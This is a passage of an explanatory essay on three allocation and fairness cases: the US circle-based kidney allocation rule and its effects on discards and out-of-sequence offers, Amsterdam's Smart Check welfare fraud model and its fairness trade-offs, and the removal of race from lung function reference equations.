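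The transplant rate rose by 29%, from 29.9 to 38.6 per 100 years that patients spent actively waiting. The number of transplants rose by only 13%, from 34,368 to 38,707. The rate rose more because the total time that patients spent actively waiting fell by about 13%. The rule should not be credited with all of the additional transplants, because a rule about who gets a kidney does not create more donors, and procurement organizations were recovering more kidneys every year.

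Changes in who received the kidneys are better evidence of the rule's effect. The transplant rate rose by 81% for patients with antibodies against 80 to 97% of donors, by 46% for those who had been on dialysis for at least three years when they joined the list, and by 40 to 62% for children, depending on their age. These groups all gained more than the average patient, as the simulation had predicted for similar groups. Rates also rose by 38% for Black patients and by 35% for Hispanic and Asian patients. In January 2023, near the end of the period, the network began correcting the waiting times of patients affected by a race-based estimate of kidney function. This may have contributed slightly to the gain for Black patients.

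The evidence on whether the rule achieved its main aim, making patients' chances more equal, is much less detailed than the evidence on its side effects. The share of kidneys that went to a hospital outside the donor's service area doubled, from 30% to 60%. The number of transplants rose in 35 areas and fell in 21. Some areas had to lose kidneys for others to gain them, but these counts do not show whether patients' chances became more equal. That depends on whether the areas that lost kidneys were the ones where patients had waited least. Cron and colleagues noted in 2023 that the network's one-year evaluation had not assessed geographic disparities, and their own study did not measure them either.

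Mohan, Yu and colleagues examined 96,834 recovered kidneys in *Increasing Discards as an Unintended Consequence of Recent Changes* (2023) and found that the share that went unused rose from 21% to 25%. The share rose both in areas where the procurement organization had a high performance rating and in areas where it had a low one. It did not rise for the best kidneys, of which only 3% went unused in either period.

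| Kidneys not used | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Donor aged 18 to 60 | 16% | 21% |
| Donor aged 60 or over | 54% | 60% |
| Donor died after the heart stopped | 22% | 31% |
| Donor died after loss of brain function | 20% | 23% |

Transplants and unused kidneys could both rise because surgeons recovered more kidneys overall. Cron and colleagues compared the same nine and a half months in 2020 and 2021 and found that the number of kidneys recovered rose by 2,630 and the number unused rose by 1,327. For every two additional kidneys recovered, about one more patient received a transplant and one more kidney went unused.

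### More hospitals for every kidney

Cron and colleagues give the example of a donor's hospital that had nine transplant hospitals in its old service area and has 40 in its new circle. The patients who have waited longest are now spread across all 40. *Increased Logistical Burden in Circle-based Kidney Allocation* (Wood, VanDerwerken and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first 50 patients on the list were at a median of five hospitals before the change and 11 after it. This adds work because a hospital that doesn't want a kidney will often refuse it for all of its patients, so five decisions may once have been enough to get through those 50 patients, where 11 are needed now. The workload increased most in the Northeast, where hospitals are close together, and less in the West.

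Cron and colleagues found that a typical hospital received offers from 115 donors a month before the change and 195 afterwards. The median number of hospitals that considered a donor's kidneys before one accepted rose from two to four. For the kidneys with the shortest expected life, it rose from five to ten. At one hospital, physicians spent 25 hours a month evaluating offers, and coordinators spent 91 hours on related work. This extra work did not generally lead to more transplants. The median hospital performed six a month in both periods, and hospitals whose offers increased most did not increase their transplants more than others did.

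The national acceptance rate, adjusted for the kind of offer, did not change significantly, so hospitals did not become noticeably more selective. The registry's assumption that hospitals would behave much as before may therefore have been less of a problem than its failure to account for the time offers take. Even if every hospital applies the same standards as before, a kidney takes longer to place when it has to be offered to twice as many of them.

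Distance alone probably can't explain the delay. The median journey grew by 49 nautical miles, or roughly an hour by road, while the median time in cold storage grew by 2.3 hours. Fewer kidneys travelled beyond 250 nautical miles, where flying becomes more likely. Wood and colleagues think the larger number of hospitals is a plausible cause of the delay.

Hospitals can reduce this work with filters that automatically skip their patients when a kidney is of a kind they would never accept. However, *Use of Offer Bypass Filters under the Circular Kidney Allocation System* (Yu, King and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding by the same researchers that hospitals with stricter filters did not accept a higher share of the offers they still received. These hospitals were apparently not filtering out the kidneys they would later refuse.

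### Kidneys offered out of turn

When a kidney will soon become unusable, a procurement organization may stop following the order of the list and offer it to a hospital that is likely to accept it. This practice, called *out-of-sequence allocation*, can save a kidney that would otherwise go unused, but the skipped patients lose an offer that the rules entitled them to.

Punjala and colleagues found that the share of transplanted kidneys allocated out of sequence rose from 1.5% between late 2014 and March 2021 to 13% in the period after the change. By 2024 it was 22.6%, or 4,595 kidneys, according to ConsultantLive's *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*. Estimates vary because staff record the reason for skipping a patient in different ways. HRSA (2025) noted that staff increasingly choose a code for "other", and a count based only on the standard codes would miss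 those cases.

Organizations often leave the list before it is a last resort. The median point at which they left it moved from position 393 to position 28, as Yu (2026) explains in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*. Only 7% of the out-of-sequence kidneys that Punjala and colleagues examined were in the lowest-quality group, while 15% were in the highest. Many hospitals do refuse some of these kidneys first. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation*, a national study of 2022 and 2023, reports that a third of out-of-sequence kidneys had at least 100 refusals. It also found that the practice varied widely, with the out-of-sequence share ranging from 0% at some procurement organizations to 43% at others.

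Such large differences suggest that the circles are not the only cause, because every organization must follow the same rule. Punjala and colleagues also point to federal performance measures announced in 2022, under which an organization that finds too few organs can lose its certification. The measures encourage organizations to recover kidneys that are harder to place, and pressure to reduce waste then encourages them to place those kidneys quickly.

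Skipping the list can undo some of the fairness that the rule was meant to create. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026) reports that University of Wisconsin patients who received a kidney out of sequence had waited an average of 996 days, compared with 1,399 days for other recipients. The out-of-sequence recipients were about half as likely to have substantial levels of antibodies (10% against 21%) and more likely to have received a transplant before they needed dialysis (20% against 11%). The circles were supposed to help patients with long waits and many antibodies, among others. The two groups did not differ by sex or race, and their survival over four years was similar.

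These figures come from one hospital, and they don't prove that anyone lost a transplant. If a kidney would otherwise have gone unused, giving it to a patient who has waited less time helps that patient without harming the others. If the next person on the list would have accepted it, that person has lost a transplant. The data rarely show which happened. In the study by Punjala and colleagues, out-of-sequence kidneys had spent a median of 23 hours in the cold, compared with 19 for others. Organizations may have allocated these kidneys out of sequence because they were already delayed, but the kidneys still did not reach patients sooner than usual.

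### How much of the waste the rule caused

The title of Mohan and colleagues' paper attributes the increase in unused kidneys to the new rule, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish this by itself. The pandemic began a year before the change, and the share of kidneys going unused was already rising. Procurement organizations were also recovering kidneys from more donors who were older, had worse kidney function or donated after their hearts had stopped.

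Wood, VanDerwerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosing the Recent Decrease in Utilization of Deceased Donor Kidneys*, tried to separate these causes. They calculated that 2,334 more kidneys would have reached a patient between March 2021 and January 2023 if the share of kidneys going unused had stayed at its earlier level of 21.2%. They divided this loss as follows.

| Explanation | Kidneys | Share |
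|---|---|---|
| Delays in accepting offers under the new rule | 769 | 33% |
| More kidneys from less suitable donors | 994 | 43% |
| An earlier upward trend, otherwise unexplained | 542 | 23% |

The pandemic had no significant overall effect. By this estimate, delays under the new rule prevented about 410 transplants a year, or roughly 2% of the total. The simulation had forecast a 2% fall in the transplant rate, but the similarity is probably a coincidence because the simulation could not represent the delays.

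A shift toward older donors could have raised the share of kidneys that went unused. Before the policy change, 54% of kidneys from donors over 60 went unused, compared with 16% from younger adults. If the share of kidneys from older donors had grown by five percentage points, that alone would have raised the overall unused share by about two points. Mohan and colleagues might object that the unused share rose within most categories of donor, and that the kidneys were of similar overall quality before and after. The median moved only from 48 to 51 on a scale where 0 is best and 100 is worst, though a median can hide changes at the extremes, which matter most here.

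The division in the table is still uncertain because it relies on statistical associations and the causes can reinforce each other. For example, a kidney from an older donor may be transplanted if the process is quick but go unused if it is slow. A younger donor's kidney might have been transplanted despite the delay, so attributing the loss to either age or delay is somewhat arbitrary. The larger increase among donors whose hearts had stopped is consistent with delays most affecting kidneys that were already hard to place.

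The evidence that the rule complicated placement is stronger. After adjusting for earlier trends and the mix of donors, Cron and colleagues found that the number of hospitals needed to place a kidney jumped by 1.7 as soon as the rule took effect. An ageing donor population or a gradual trend would not produce a sudden jump in that month.

The donor mix also affects how bad the higher unused share is. Suppose an organization recovers 100 kidneys and places 80, then starts recovering another 20 from older donors and places eight of them. Its unused share rises from 20% to 27%, but eight more people have a working kidney. Wood and colleagues regard the part of the increase that came from older donors as good for patients. But a faster process might have saved the 769 kidneys they attribute to delays.

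### Federal action and the planned replacement

The share of donated kidneys that went unused kept rising, to 29.3% in 2024, according to the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* by Lentine, Smith and colleagues. Transplants from deceased donors reached a record that year, but adults received only 170 more than in 2023. The share of patients who needed dialysis soon after a transplant appears to have levelled off since 2022.

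The federal government has so far concentrated on out-of-sequence offers. On 21 February 2025, HRSA (2025) directed the network to propose clearer allocation rules and a plan to make its members comply with them, according to the network's reply (OPTN, 2025). Officials settled on a standard definition of the practice in June. In August the health department published a dashboard showing that 15.2% of all organ allocations in June had been out of sequence, as Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports. The article puts the 2024 figure at 19% of transplants from deceased donors, though the two percentages may not measure the same thing.

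The legal dispute concerns an exception for organs that would otherwise go to waste. The network's page *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* sets out the health department's view that this exception lets transplant hospitals choose a different patient but does not let procurement organizations skip the list. According to the page, the practice has also not prevented waste, because the share of unused organs has risen along with it. This is weak evidence, because both would rise if kidneys became harder to place, and even more kidneys might have gone unused without skipping the list. In May 2025 the dialysis patient organization DPC (2025) urged HRSA to investigate whether skipping the list saves organs. One way to find out would be to compare similar kidneys at procurement organizations that often skip the list and at those that rarely do.

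The number of deceased kidney donors fell from 15,937 in 2024 to 15,274 in 2025, the first decline in more than a decade, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). Thousands of people had left donor registries after reports that organ recovery had begun while some patients still showed signs of life. At two kidneys per donor, about 1,300 fewer kidneys were available. But HealthDay's *Mistrust fuels drop in deceased organ donations, kidney transplants* (2026) reports that total kidney transplants fell by only 116. Living donors provided 102 more kidneys than in 2024, so transplants from deceased donors must have fallen by about 220. The share of deceased donors' kidneys that went unused therefore probably fell in the same year that the government began to discourage out-of-sequence offers. This does not show that such offers were unnecessary, because organizations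 may also have recovered fewer of the kidneys that are hardest to place.

The circles were meant to be temporary. The network planned to replace them with *continuous distribution*, which would give each patient a single score combining medical priority, distance and other factors, with no fixed distance cutoff. The national study of out-of-sequence allocation reports that concern about the practice halted this work.

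A system without boundaries could make placement even slower, because patients at any hospital in the country could rank near the top of the list. It could also be easier to adjust, since the network could give distance more weight if kidneys were taking too long to place. In 2022, Wood and colleagues recommended that policymakers count how many hospitals appear among the first 50 offers under any proposed score before adopting it. This count depends almost entirely on how the rule ranks patients, so it requires few assumptions about which kidneys hospitals will accept. Analysts could have used it to compare the circles with the old service areas before 2021. Wood and colleagues also suggested letting the weight on distance vary by region, because the circles had added more work in the Northeast than in the West.

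## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

Unlike the American kidney network, which had to rely on a simulation that left out the delays, Amsterdam could test its welfare model on real applications before using it, but the results still didn't hold in live use. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The city changed the training data until that gap almost disappeared. But in the live pilot of 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants and women more often than men, and it increased the number of investigations. A conflict between measures of fairness was part of the problem, but it is narrower than people often suppose and doesn't explain why the bias changed direction in the pilot.

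### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of applicants. More than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). An applicant who had done nothing wrong could face an intrusive check and a delayed payment.

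In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over this first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. People who receive welfare by mistake may have to pay it back. The city projected that each year the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

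Officials had good reason to worry about bias. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

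### The model and its first test

Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. Its 15 inputs included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

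The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the false positive share, the proportion of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden that groups should bear equally. It rejected the false discovery rate, the proportion of flags that are wrong, because it considered this more a measure of the model's efficiency than of its effect on vulnerable groups.

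The model did badly by the city's chosen measure. Lighthouse Reports found that it was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

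### How reweighting works

The data scientists tried to correct the bias by *reweighting*, which changes how much each past case counts in training the model. They grouped the cases by nationality and by whether they had been worth investigating, then adjusted the weights.

| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western nationality | Counts more | Counts less |
| Non-Western nationality | Counts less | Counts more |

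Suppose 200 of the 500 Western applicants in the data are worth investigating, compared with 300 of the 500 non-Western applicants. Any feature that is more common among non-Western applicants will then help predict who is worth investigating, even if it only reveals their nationality.

A standard way to choose the weights is to divide the number of cases each cell of the table would hold if nationality made no difference by the number it actually holds. Half of the 1,000 cases were Western and half were worth investigating, so each cell would hold 250. Each case therefore counts as 1.25 in the two cells that hold 200 (Western cases worth investigating and non-Western cases not worth investigating) and as 0.83 in the two that hold 300.

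In the weighted data, half of each group is worth investigating. A feature that only distinguishes the two groups no longer helps with prediction, so the software gives it less influence on the score. The city needed people's nationality to calculate the weights, but the finished model scores new applicants without it.

Reweighting doesn't directly equalize the false positive shares, so the city had to run the new model and check them. The shares for Western and non-Western nationals were almost the same. Internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

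However, the city had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already flagged more often than other innocent applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened this gap. This may be because a model that relies less on features associated with nationality has to rely more on others, some of which may be more common among parents. The city missed the problem because it did not include parenthood in its bias analysis.

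Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting might remove the average bias against migrants but leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Each added characteristic leaves a smaller group of people, which makes bias harder to detect.

### The pilot

The city used the model on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city gives April as the start. The model did not reject anyone. When the model flagged an application, one enforcement worker checked whether it merited an investigation, a second investigated, and someone in another department made the decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

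The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. It led to more investigations than before, and the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed.

The city gives a more favourable account on a project page at openresearch.amsterdam, which says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' analysis. If the city investigated more people and found problems in about the same share of cases, it must also have investigated more people who had no problems. The city's account fits the earlier tests better than it fits the pilot. Lighthouse Reports also depended on the city for its figures, because privacy law prevented officials from sharing individual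 records. Officials ran the journalists' code and returned the totals, but could not exactly reproduce some of the city's own earlier results.

### Two ways to equalize wrong flags

Lighthouse Reports published detailed figures for the original model, before reweighting. The last two rows below follow from the others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
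| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Base rate | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| False negative rate | 55.6% | 40.8% |

Multiplying the share of applicants flagged by the false discovery rate (the share of flags that were wrong) gives the false positive share, which is 13.7% for Dutch applicants (34.58% × 39.60%) and 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants (53.04% × 33.33%). The model was therefore more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants, although its flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. Which group it treated worse depends on the measure.

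The share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so the city could bring it down to 13.7% by reducing either number. It could keep flagging 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants but make the flags more accurate, with a false discovery rate of 25.8%. Or it could leave the accuracy of the flags unchanged and flag only 41.1% of non-Dutch applicants. These two options would affect the other measures very differently.

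| Gap between the two groups | Original model | More accurate flags | Fewer flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 0 | 0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 13.8 points | 6.3 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 8.1 points | 8.1 points |
| False negative rate | 14.8 points | 21.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 18.5 points | 6.5 points |

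Making the flags more accurate would more than double the gap in false discovery rates, while issuing fewer flags would leave that gap unchanged and narrow all the others. A crude way to issue fewer would be to cancel 22.5% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random. The city would then find about eight fewer problem applications for every 100 non-Dutch applicants.

Dutch law might not allow it. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Dutch human rights institute, explains that protected characteristics such as nationality generally can't be an explicit factor in a decision, with a few exceptions such as positive action for disadvantaged groups. A higher threshold for non-Dutch applicants would raise the same legal question. Its results would also usually fall between the two columns, because it removes the least certain flags first, which makes the rest more accurate.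 Reweighting probably had a similar effect, since Lighthouse Reports found that it narrowed the gap in false positives but substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates.

### What the impossibility results prove

Lighthouse Reports argues that this trade-off is mathematically guaranteed if groups differ in how often they are worth investigating, so that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The example of fewer flags shows that this claim is too strong. The argument draws on two proofs that grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending.

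The news organization ProPublica had shown that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk label. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be true and that one followed from the other. In the disputed Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white ones reoffended. The earlier formula links the error measures through the base rate, so when base rates differ, an imperfect tool can't have the same false discovery, false positive and false negative rates in both groups.

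In that formula, the false positive rate is proportional to base rate ÷ (1 − base rate). In Amsterdam's data, that ratio is 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had equalized the false discovery and false negative rates across the two groups, the false positive rate would still have been about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that estimate a probability, with no threshold involved. They considered three conditions:

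- **Calibration within groups:** Among people in each group who receive a given score, such as 30%, that proportion really has the property.
- **Balance for the negative class:** People without the property have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** People with the property have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of people without the property and *y* the average score of people with it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so *b* = (1 − *b*)*x* + *by*, which rearranges to *b*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *b*)*x*. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *b* differs, the equation can hold for both only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Everyone without the property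 then scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1, which is perfect prediction. The proof also applies to scores that people assign by hand.

Both results rule out exact equality on several measures at once, but a change that brings groups closer to equality on one measure can still do so on others. The original model was far from equal on most measures, and flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would have narrowed the gaps on four of them without widening the gap on the fifth. Neither result covers the false positive share, the measure Amsterdam chose, which depends on both the base rate and the false positive rate.

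A city can have more models to choose from if it accepts small differences in error rates between groups. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, worked out which combinations of error rates are possible under this condition, then looked for such models using five real datasets. They found many that kept the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the false discovery rate close to equal across groups, even when base rates differed moderately. Such models were easier to find when the programme could select only a few people. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjusted models' outputs to improve three conflicting fairness measures at once and lost little performance. Another study, summarized in *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), reached a similar conclusion on 18 datasets.

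How much this helps depends on how small the gaps must be. In an approximate version of their theorem, Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the gaps on all three conditions can shrink toward zero together only if the base rates become nearly equal or prediction becomes nearly perfect. With fewer flags in Amsterdam, the gaps in the three error rates that Chouldechova's formula links would be 6.3, 8.1 and 1.5 points. Those gaps would satisfy an official who could accept a difference of 10 points but not one who insisted on 2.

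The base rates may be unreliable because they come from investigators' judgments, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the true difference in base rates would be smaller than the recorded one, and the measures would conflict less.

### Why the pilot differed from the tests

No theorem made the reversal in the pilot inevitable. The impossibility results compare several measures on the same set of people, while the reversal happened on one measure, the false positive share, when the city moved from one set of people to another.

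The reweighted model showed almost no gap by nationality in testing, but was biased against Dutch nationals when the city piloted it. Lighthouse Reports instead compares the pilot with the original model, which was biased against non-Dutch applicants, and this makes the change look larger.

#### The training data and the threshold

More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The model had learned from people who already looked suspicious to someone. The published figures have base rates of 47% and 60%, which suggests that they also describe past investigations rather than ordinary applicants.

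This difference can produce many wrong flags. Suppose a model catches half of all problem applications and wrongly flags 26% of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications have problems, it flags 380, 34% of them wrongly. If only 70 have problems, it flags 277, 87% of them wrongly. The pilot did not go this badly, perhaps because ordinary applicants with nothing to hide look less suspicious than those whom caseworkers had sent to investigators. But Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for live use, and that raising it would have been an easy way to reduce flags.

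A lower base rate alone, however, would have led to a bias against non-Dutch applicants, not the bias against Dutch nationals seen in the pilot. In the published data, 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of the others had no problem. A model that wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group would therefore have flagged 26% of the Dutch applicants without a problem and 34% of the non-Dutch ones. If these rates had stayed the same in a population where hardly anyone had a problem, the model would have wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants. The pilot showed the reverse, so the false positive rates must have changed too, unless that result was due to chance.

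#### A different population

Several things could have changed those rates. Caseworkers had wrongly suspected all the blameless people in the training data, and they had made this mistake more often with Dutch nationals and women. These people may not have resembled the blameless applicants of 2023. The mix of applicants could also have changed since the test period, which fell in the second year of the pandemic.

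The threshold could also have contributed. Equal shares of wrong flags at one threshold don't guarantee equal shares at another, so if ordinary applicants' scores were distributed differently from those in the test data, the same threshold could have divided the groups differently.

Staff decided whether each flag in the pilot was right. The model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, as caseworkers had before. This may be a coincidence, or staff may have judged flagged cases differently depending on who the applicant was.

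#### Chance

A pilot of 1,600 applications is small for comparing error rates between groups. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, or 80 people. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 women were wrongly flagged, a difference of 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 point lower for women to about 5 points higher, so the true gap could be zero. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same 22% relative gap would be barely statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

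Lighthouse Reports examined eight ways of dividing applicants, including three age limits, and most of the gaps reversed in the pilot. These divisions overlap, so several reversals may not be much stronger evidence than one. For example, if the pilot happened to include more young Dutch women with unusual finances, that could shift several comparisons at once.

### The decision to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but he conceded that the city could not rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not meet its own condition of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the model, plus €35,000 on a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

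Some critics had opposed the project regardless of the test results. The Participation Council, which represented welfare recipients, told the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response to its objections, the city removed age from the model but did not abandon it. De Zwart thought the city had followed all the usual advice on responsible AI to carry out a fundamentally bad idea, and suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

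Weerts likewise argues that fairness measures and technical corrections are never enough to detect or prevent discrimination, because much depends on what happens to people after selection and whether they can challenge mistakes. Under Dutch law, a neutral-looking rule that particularly disadvantages a protected group can still be legal if it serves a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way to achieve it. Smart Check's performance is therefore relevant to its legality, since a model that finds problems no more reliably than caseworkers would be hard to defend as necessary.

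Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objects that ending the pilot meant going back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The pilot could not show which process was worse, but the city required only the model to be free of discrimination.

The city has been slower to examine its staff. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and then postponed it several times. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink told the council in 2024 that the enforcement department would pilot random checks alongside those prompted by suspicion. Random checks could show how often people nobody suspects have made mistakes, which neither the caseworkers' records nor the model's training data could show. Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would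 not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

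## Removing race from lung function equations

In 2023 the American Thoracic Society (ATS), a professional society for lung specialists, recommended that doctors stop using a patient's race to decide what counts as a normal lung test result. A national projection found that this would make Black people's lungs look weaker on average and white people's look stronger. The change can both help and harm the same person, because weak lungs can entitle someone to compensation but also bar them from a job. Black veterans could receive $1.1 billion a year more in disability payments, while about 750,000 more Black adults would fail a medical standard for firefighters. Both figures overstate the practical effect, and by late 2026 hospitals had adopted the change faster than the agencies that decide on compensation and jobs.

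### How race entered the calculation

In *spirometry*, a patient breathes in fully and blows out as hard as possible. A spirometer records how much air comes out in the first second (FEV1) and in total (the forced vital capacity, or FVC). A low ratio of FEV1 to FVC suggests blocked airways, as in asthma. If both volumes are low but the ratio is normal, the cause could be stiff lungs, weak muscles or something else, and doctors often order more tests.

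A volume in litres means little by itself, because tall people have larger lungs than short people and lung function declines with age. Doctors therefore divide a patient's volume by the volume expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. They call the result the *percent of predicted* and usually consider 80 to 120% normal. The expected volume comes from a *reference equation*, which researchers fit to measurements from healthy non-smokers.

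For decades, many of these equations also adjusted for race. In 1978 a federal standard on cotton dust required employers to compare textile workers' results with those of healthy people in Tucson, Arizona. The Tucson study had included no African Americans, so the standard recommended multiplying its values by 0.85 for Black workers, according to a training guide from NIOSH, the federal institute for occupational safety and health. If the predicted volume was 4 litres for a white worker, it was 3.4 litres for a Black worker of the same age, sex and height. A reading of 3 litres was 75% of the predicted volume for the white worker and 88% for the Black worker, which was comfortably normal.

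*Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) traces how the practice spread to compensation. An influential 1974 study of 244 men who had worked with asbestos found that healthy Black men had lower average lung volumes than healthy white men. The researchers favoured biological explanations, such as chest size, and thought social and economic factors might be unimportant. The study also found no racial difference in the breathing capacity men needed to reach a given level of exertion, which is arguably more relevant to whether they can work. Nevertheless, by 1984 the American Medical Association had added a fixed adjustment for Black people to its *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*, which most US states now use in workers' compensation.

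Race-specific criteria for lung damage could save employers money. In the 1990s, Owens Corning faced an asbestos lawsuit in Baltimore and argued that Black workers could not join the suit unless they met such criteria. The company relied on the American Thoracic Society and American Medical Association guidelines of the time. A judge rejected the argument in 1999.

### Why lung specialists changed course

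One objection to race-specific equations is that race is a poor proxy for the causes of differences in lung function. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* notes that genetic ancestry contributes to differences between populations, but that race is no substitute for ancestry and that exposures such as pollution also matter. People whose surroundings have already damaged their lungs can also seem healthy enough to be included in a reference study. If this is more common among Black participants, a race-specific equation treats the damage as normal.

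Another objection is that the adjustment doesn't help doctors predict illness. According to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025), low lung function has similar implications for mortality whatever a patient's race. In the diabetes example of Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, by contrast, a model that ignored race misjudged patients' risk. If two people with the same lung function face the same risk, the usual argument for a single risk threshold favours leaving race out.

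The Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research effort, published separate equations for different racial groups in 2012. In 2022 it introduced GLI Global, a weighted average of those equations, to replace them. The new equation is race-neutral in that nobody has to choose an equation by race, so two people of the same age, sex and height get the same prediction. The prediction usually goes up for Black patients and down for white and Hispanic patients.

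*From Recommendation to Reality*, a 2026 commentary, reports that most surveyed clinicians favoured GLI Global, mainly for reasons of equity, but only half could correctly answer two questions about how results would change. It also points out that the switch to GLI Global does not extend to some related tests, such as the one for how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood, which still rely on data from European populations alone.

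### One reading, opposite consequences

Suppose a Black veteran who wants to become a firefighter has an FEV1 of 2.25 litres, a normal FEV1/FVC ratio of 0.82 and no history of asthma. The race-based equation predicts an FEV1 of 3.0 litres, so his or her reading is 75% of predicted. The race-neutral equation predicts 3.3 litres, so the same reading is 68% of predicted.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives a disability rating of 10% for an FEV1 between 71 and 80% of predicted, and 30% for one between 56 and 70%. The new equation therefore raises this veteran's rating from 10% to 30%, which adds about $4,100 a year at 2023 rates. The firefighting standard used in the national projection disqualifies anyone with an FEV1 below 70%, so the veteran also becomes ineligible for that job.

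The table adds an invented white veteran of the same age, sex and height, with a slightly better reading and the same ratio.

| | Black veteran | White veteran |
|---|---|---|
| FEV1 | 2.25 litres | 2.40 litres |
| Race-based prediction | 3.0 litres | 3.5 litres |
| Percent of predicted | 75% | 69% |
| Race-neutral prediction | 3.3 litres | 3.3 litres |
| Percent of predicted | 68% | 73% |
| Disability rating | 10% → 30% | 30% → 10% |
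| Firefighting | Eligible → disqualified | Disqualified → eligible |

The new equation in effect moves the thresholds, even though they are still set at 70% of predicted. With the old equations, 70% of predicted was 2.10 litres for the Black veteran and 2.45 for the white one. With the new equation, it is 2.31 litres for both. Before the change, the white veteran had stronger lungs but a higher disability rating, and could not become a firefighter, while the Black veteran could. The new equation removes both anomalies, so the Black veteran gets a fairer disability rating but can no longer become a firefighter.

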